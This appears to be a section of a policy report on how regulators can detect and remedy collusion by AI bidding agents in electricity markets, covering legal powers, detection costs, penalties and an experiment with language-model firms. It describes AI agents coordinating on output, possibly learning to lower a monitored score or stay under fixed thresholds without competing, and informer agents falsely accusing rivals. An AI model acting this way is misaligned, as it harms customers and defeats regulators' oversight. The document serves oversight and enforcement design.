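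Australia's market rules prohibit false or misleading bids, but they let a generator change its bid based on what it expects to happen, even if that expectation is neither likely nor reasonable. AEMC staff think this leaves generators a lot of room to shift output between price bands and respond to one another. The rule is also hard to apply to software, because a reinforcement learner has a table or a network of numbers but no stated expectation to check.

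The CMA has a more flexible power. In a *market investigation*, it examines whether something about a market harms competition, and it can impose remedies without accusing any firm of breaking the law. It says it may be able to use this power against coordination without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. An investigator would still have to show harm to competition, but the statistical and behavioural evidence described so far is much better suited to showing harm than to proving an agreement.

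Ofgem referred the British energy market for investigation in June 2014 (Littlechild, 2016, *CMA energy market investigation*), though not because of algorithms. The final report took two years. In a case about software, firms might replace their agents several times in that period, so remedies would have to address the conditions that allowed coordination as well as the particular programs.

There is also a proposal to abolish the independent panel that decides these investigations. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, objects that the panel gives each case a fresh look, and that without it the CMA would investigate, prosecute and judge the same firms. It wants any such change to include a right of appeal on the merits. That right matters more if the evidence comes from simulations, because a tribunal that reviews only the procedure might never examine whether the simulator was reliable.

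### Who can demand the code and logs

Competition authorities in the EU, UK, US and Australia can compel firms to produce documents and data during an investigation, including code, prompts and logs. The authorities usually need grounds for suspicion first, so they cannot easily use these powers to look for coordination across a whole market.

Asking a firm to run its agents is a bigger demand than asking for their files. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA require certain very large digital firms to perform a test or demonstration. ICLE's submission discusses a proposal to extend powers to investigate algorithms to firms outside that group. If the extension covered power companies, it might let the CMA order the forced-deviation tests that no single firm can arrange.

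Energy regulators have narrower but more routine access. EU regulators can ask for a description of a trading algorithm and its controls. In Australia, a participant that changes its bid must keep records made at the time. AEMC staff say these should show the information behind the decision, the basis for the strategy, and who authorised its activation and use. In practice, the records may contain little detail. The staff understand that the bid files created by Fluence's Mosaic software comply with the rules but are relatively simplistic and contain limited information.

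The Australian Energy Regulator has also finalised a Market Monitoring Information Order. Tesla expects the order to show how contract markets affect the auction price, which would help investigators identify which generators would benefit from a high price.

Software suppliers may fall outside an energy regulator's ordinary powers because they don't hold a licence. Ofgem has said that the power to conduct formal market studies would let it obtain information from unlicensed companies, such as price comparison websites. The same reasoning should apply to a company that rents out a bidding optimiser.

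### Whether detection costs too much

AEMC staff wrote that detecting algorithmic collusion, "even if possible, may be prohibitively expensive". They saw this as one part of a trilemma. The other two parts were that waiting for harm is unacceptable and that banning the software would give up its benefits. The document is labelled as internal staff research, so it does not necessarily represent the commission's settled position.

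The staff gave several reasons. Firms submit a huge number of bids, and some batteries and renewable plants change theirs several times within a five-minute auction. Detection methods are new, need a lot of data and can find coordination only after it has happened. Regulators would have to keep up with computer science, engineering and finance as well as economics. Firms might also avoid useful software if they feared punishment for an unexpected result.

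The economist Matteo Courthoud showed that a list of an algorithm's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude. Retraining the algorithm from scratch could reveal whether it can, but Courthoud thought regulators could not ask firms to retrain because training takes so much time and money.

The volume of bids is the weakest of these objections, since ACER already collects far more records in a day than the number of bids firms in the NEM submit in a month. Courthoud's concern about retraining doesn't apply to a forced-deviation test, which runs copies of the agents without retraining them. The need for skilled staff and the cost of following up false flags are stronger objections.

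The cost also has to be weighed against the harm. In the example with 800 MW of demand, each €1/MWh increase in the average price costs customers about €7 million a year. A monitoring team costing €1.5 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the average price by 22 cents per MWh. A small local market could not justify such a team, but neighbouring markets could share one.

Others want regulators to monitor agents continuously. In a response to Ofgem, the economics consultancy Oxera recommended replacing static audits with mandatory continuous monitoring. It also asked Ofgem to clarify who is accountable when a regulated firm uses another company's AI. The argument for continuous monitoring is that an agent may learn something new after it passes an audit. There is a weaker case for leaving the monitoring to firms, because a firm cannot observe its rivals' agents.

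The CMA says it is already screening for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It treats the results as one kind of evidence, not a substitute for legal and economic analysis. Yu wrote in her interim plan that the electricity sector needs clear approaches to testing AI systems and monitoring them over time, though she did not mention collusion there. Her full review recommends clear governance for AI systems as they become more autonomous. The UK government planned to respond in a strategy before the end of 2026.

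Ofgem took a more relaxed view of its powers in 2024. According to City AM's *Ofgem*, it said it appeared to have enough powers to deal with important AI risks "when detected", and that it would consider tougher, statutory options if those powers failed to keep pace. But powers that work only after detection do not address the AEMC staff's concern. Ofgem's May 2026 guidance complements existing legal duties without replacing them, so it does not settle who should detect the risks.

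AEMC staff also wanted to keep pursuing detection. They recommended a working group with Australia's competition and energy regulators, and suggested that each bid could state whether the participant used AI or an automatic rebidder. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because a regulator can run simple screens all the time if it saves the agent tests for the few markets that several screens have flagged.

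### Matching the response to the evidence

A regulator may have to choose a response while it is still unsure. Acting is worthwhile if

probability of coordination > H / (H + B)

where H is the harm the response would do to an innocent market and B is its benefit in a coordinated one. Suppose that publishing bids later would cost an innocent market €1 million a year in worse forecasts and save customers €4 million in a coordinated market. The threshold is 20 per cent, so a single flag from the original screen is enough. If suspending a plant would do €20 million of harm for the same benefit, the threshold is 83 per cent, and only two independent flags would reach it. This is a guide to precautions and does not replace the legal standard for a penalty.

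Publishing less data, or publishing it later, is among the easiest responses to reverse. AEMC staff suggest delaying the publication of past bids and prices, or publishing only the grid constraints that are limiting flows. They think customers would lose little, because most cannot react to the wholesale price. There is a precedent in container shipping. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission intervened in 2016, without imposing fines, to stop companies announcing non-binding future prices.

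The repeated-game condition gives a rough estimate of the delay needed. In the earlier example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per round was deterred from undercutting if its rival reacted within about 55 rounds. In five-minute auctions that is about four and a half hours, so publishing offers a day late should remove that deterrent. But the firms in Campania seem to have used data that was two weeks old, and Dou and colleagues' traders needed only the market price, which no exchange could withhold. A delay also makes it harder for academics and journalists to find coordination.

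### Instructions and enforced rules

The CMA suggests, among other steps, that firms using language models to set prices add explicit anti-collusion constraints. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether such written rules work.

They put two language-model agents in charge of firms that both produced the same two commodities. In each round, an agent chose how much of each to make. The set-up followed an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a commodity was

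100 − total output / 2

and each firm could make one commodity for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Some pairs used two copies of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others combined two of these models.

One condition had no rules. In another, the prompt banned collusion and dividing the market. In the last, a program monitored the public results for signs of coordination and issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. A firm could earn credits towards its fines by returning to a more competitive pattern. Each condition had 90 runs.

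| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs scored as severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban did not reliably lower the average score, which fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules lowered the score for every combination of models. Of the 90 runs, 81 included at least one penalty or warning, and the first took effect around the fifth round, so the rules did not work by threat alone.

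The result is weaker evidence about prices. The collusion score measures how much each firm specialises in one commodity and how concentrated each commodity's output is. The enforcement program used the same measures, and its messages to the agents in every round listed what it monitored and how they could recover their standing. The agents may have learned to lower the score without competing any harder.

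A high collusion score doesn't require a high price. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, each firm often settled on making about 80 units of one commodity and 5 of the other, which counts as severe collusion by the formulas in *Institutional AI*. But the total output of 85 units of each commodity gives a price of 57.50. Firms acting independently would make about 73 units of each, and the price would be higher, at about 63.30. The two firms' combined profit would be 2,875 a round, slightly less than the 2,889 they would earn independently. A real cartel would make 60 units of each commodity and charge 70. The experiment in *Institutional AI* is good evidence that enforced penalties change agents' behaviour more reliably than instructions do, but it doesn't show that customers would pay less. Profits fell, but some of that fall came from the fines.

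### Fines and suspensions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues design their penalties around a simple condition. If coordination raises a firm's profit by G per round, and the firm faces a penalty of S with probability p, coordination does not pay when

p × S ≥ G.

This leaves out the penalties that honest firms would pay by mistake. If an honest firm faces the same penalty with probability f, competing also has a cost, and the condition becomes

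(p − f) × S ≥ G.

The gas plant earns $2,250 an hour at the coordinated price of $140 and nothing above its running cost at the competitive price. If the regulator tests every hour with the original screen's error rates, the penalty must be at least 2,250 / (0.80 − 0.05), or $3,000, to remove the gain from coordinating. An honest gas plant would then pay an average of $150 an hour in mistaken fines and lose money. Automatic fines therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate than a screen that only starts an inquiry.

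A suspension can hurt customers more than the coordination did. In the example with B and C, demand is 800 MW and the wind farms supply 500. If the regulator suspends B's 400 MW plant, customers need 300 MW from C whatever it charges, and C can ask for the market's price cap. It would be better to suspend the agent and keep the plant running, with a person or a simple program offering the plant's output at cost. The enforcement program in *Institutional AI* used suspension cautiously, with 12 suspensions across 90 runs and 244 refused requests, but its firms sold abstract commodities, so a suspension couldn't cause a blackout.

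Developers can also evade a penalty attached to a particular agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a penalised model by 1 per cent and release it under a new name with a clean record. A suspension should therefore cover the firm and any agent it uses in that market until the agent has passed a test.

### Overseers and informers

Software can monitor the agents, and *Institutional AI* suggests that simple software is enough. The overseer in its experiment was an ordinary program that used fixed thresholds and no language model. An agent could learn to stay just below those thresholds, but it couldn't persuade the program to overlook a case, as it might persuade an overseer that reads its explanations.

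Idowu and colleagues propose leniency for agents that inform on collusion. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and later informers would get less leniency. They also suggest placing dedicated whistleblower agents in the market. Both ideas are borrowed from enforcement against human cartels. In a European case against truck makers, for example, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Whether these ideas would work on software is much less clear. A Q-learner that holds back its orders has no concept of a cartel, so it cannot knowingly report one, and an agent rewarded for informing might learn to accuse innocent rivals.

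People are still the more promising informers when coordination happens through a shared supplier, because someone at the supplier or its clients probably knows what data the program uses. The CMA recently extended its leniency policy to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including those that use algorithms.

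### Retraining and new competitors

Retraining can break up coordination that depends on the agents' shared history. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learners from separate training runs, most of the collusion disappeared. A regulator could therefore order rival firms to retrain their agents separately, without a common simulator. The effect might not last if the agents kept learning after returning to the market. Removing past prices from an agent's inputs would be more permanent, but it could worsen the learning bias that Dou and colleagues found.

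Using different models may not be enough either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of agents from different developers scored about as high for collusion as pairs from the same developer. The CMA cites a 2026 study by Jussi Keppo and colleagues that found that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk. The two results are compatible if the number of sellers matters more than the variety of their software, since the first study never had more than two firms.

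AEMC staff consider more competition the most effective remedy. There is evidence for this from real markets, though not from markets run by agents. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators had avoided offering low-cost brands, which would have taken customers from their main brands. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three had to introduce low-cost brands to protect their market share.

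A regulator can encourage entry without first proving coordination, because cheaper connections and new transmission lines also help customers in markets where every agent competes. AEMC staff would also make it easier for customers to cut their use when prices rise. However, new power plants take years to build, and a new plant adds little competition if its owner rents the same optimiser as the incumbents and the optimiser maximises their joint profit.
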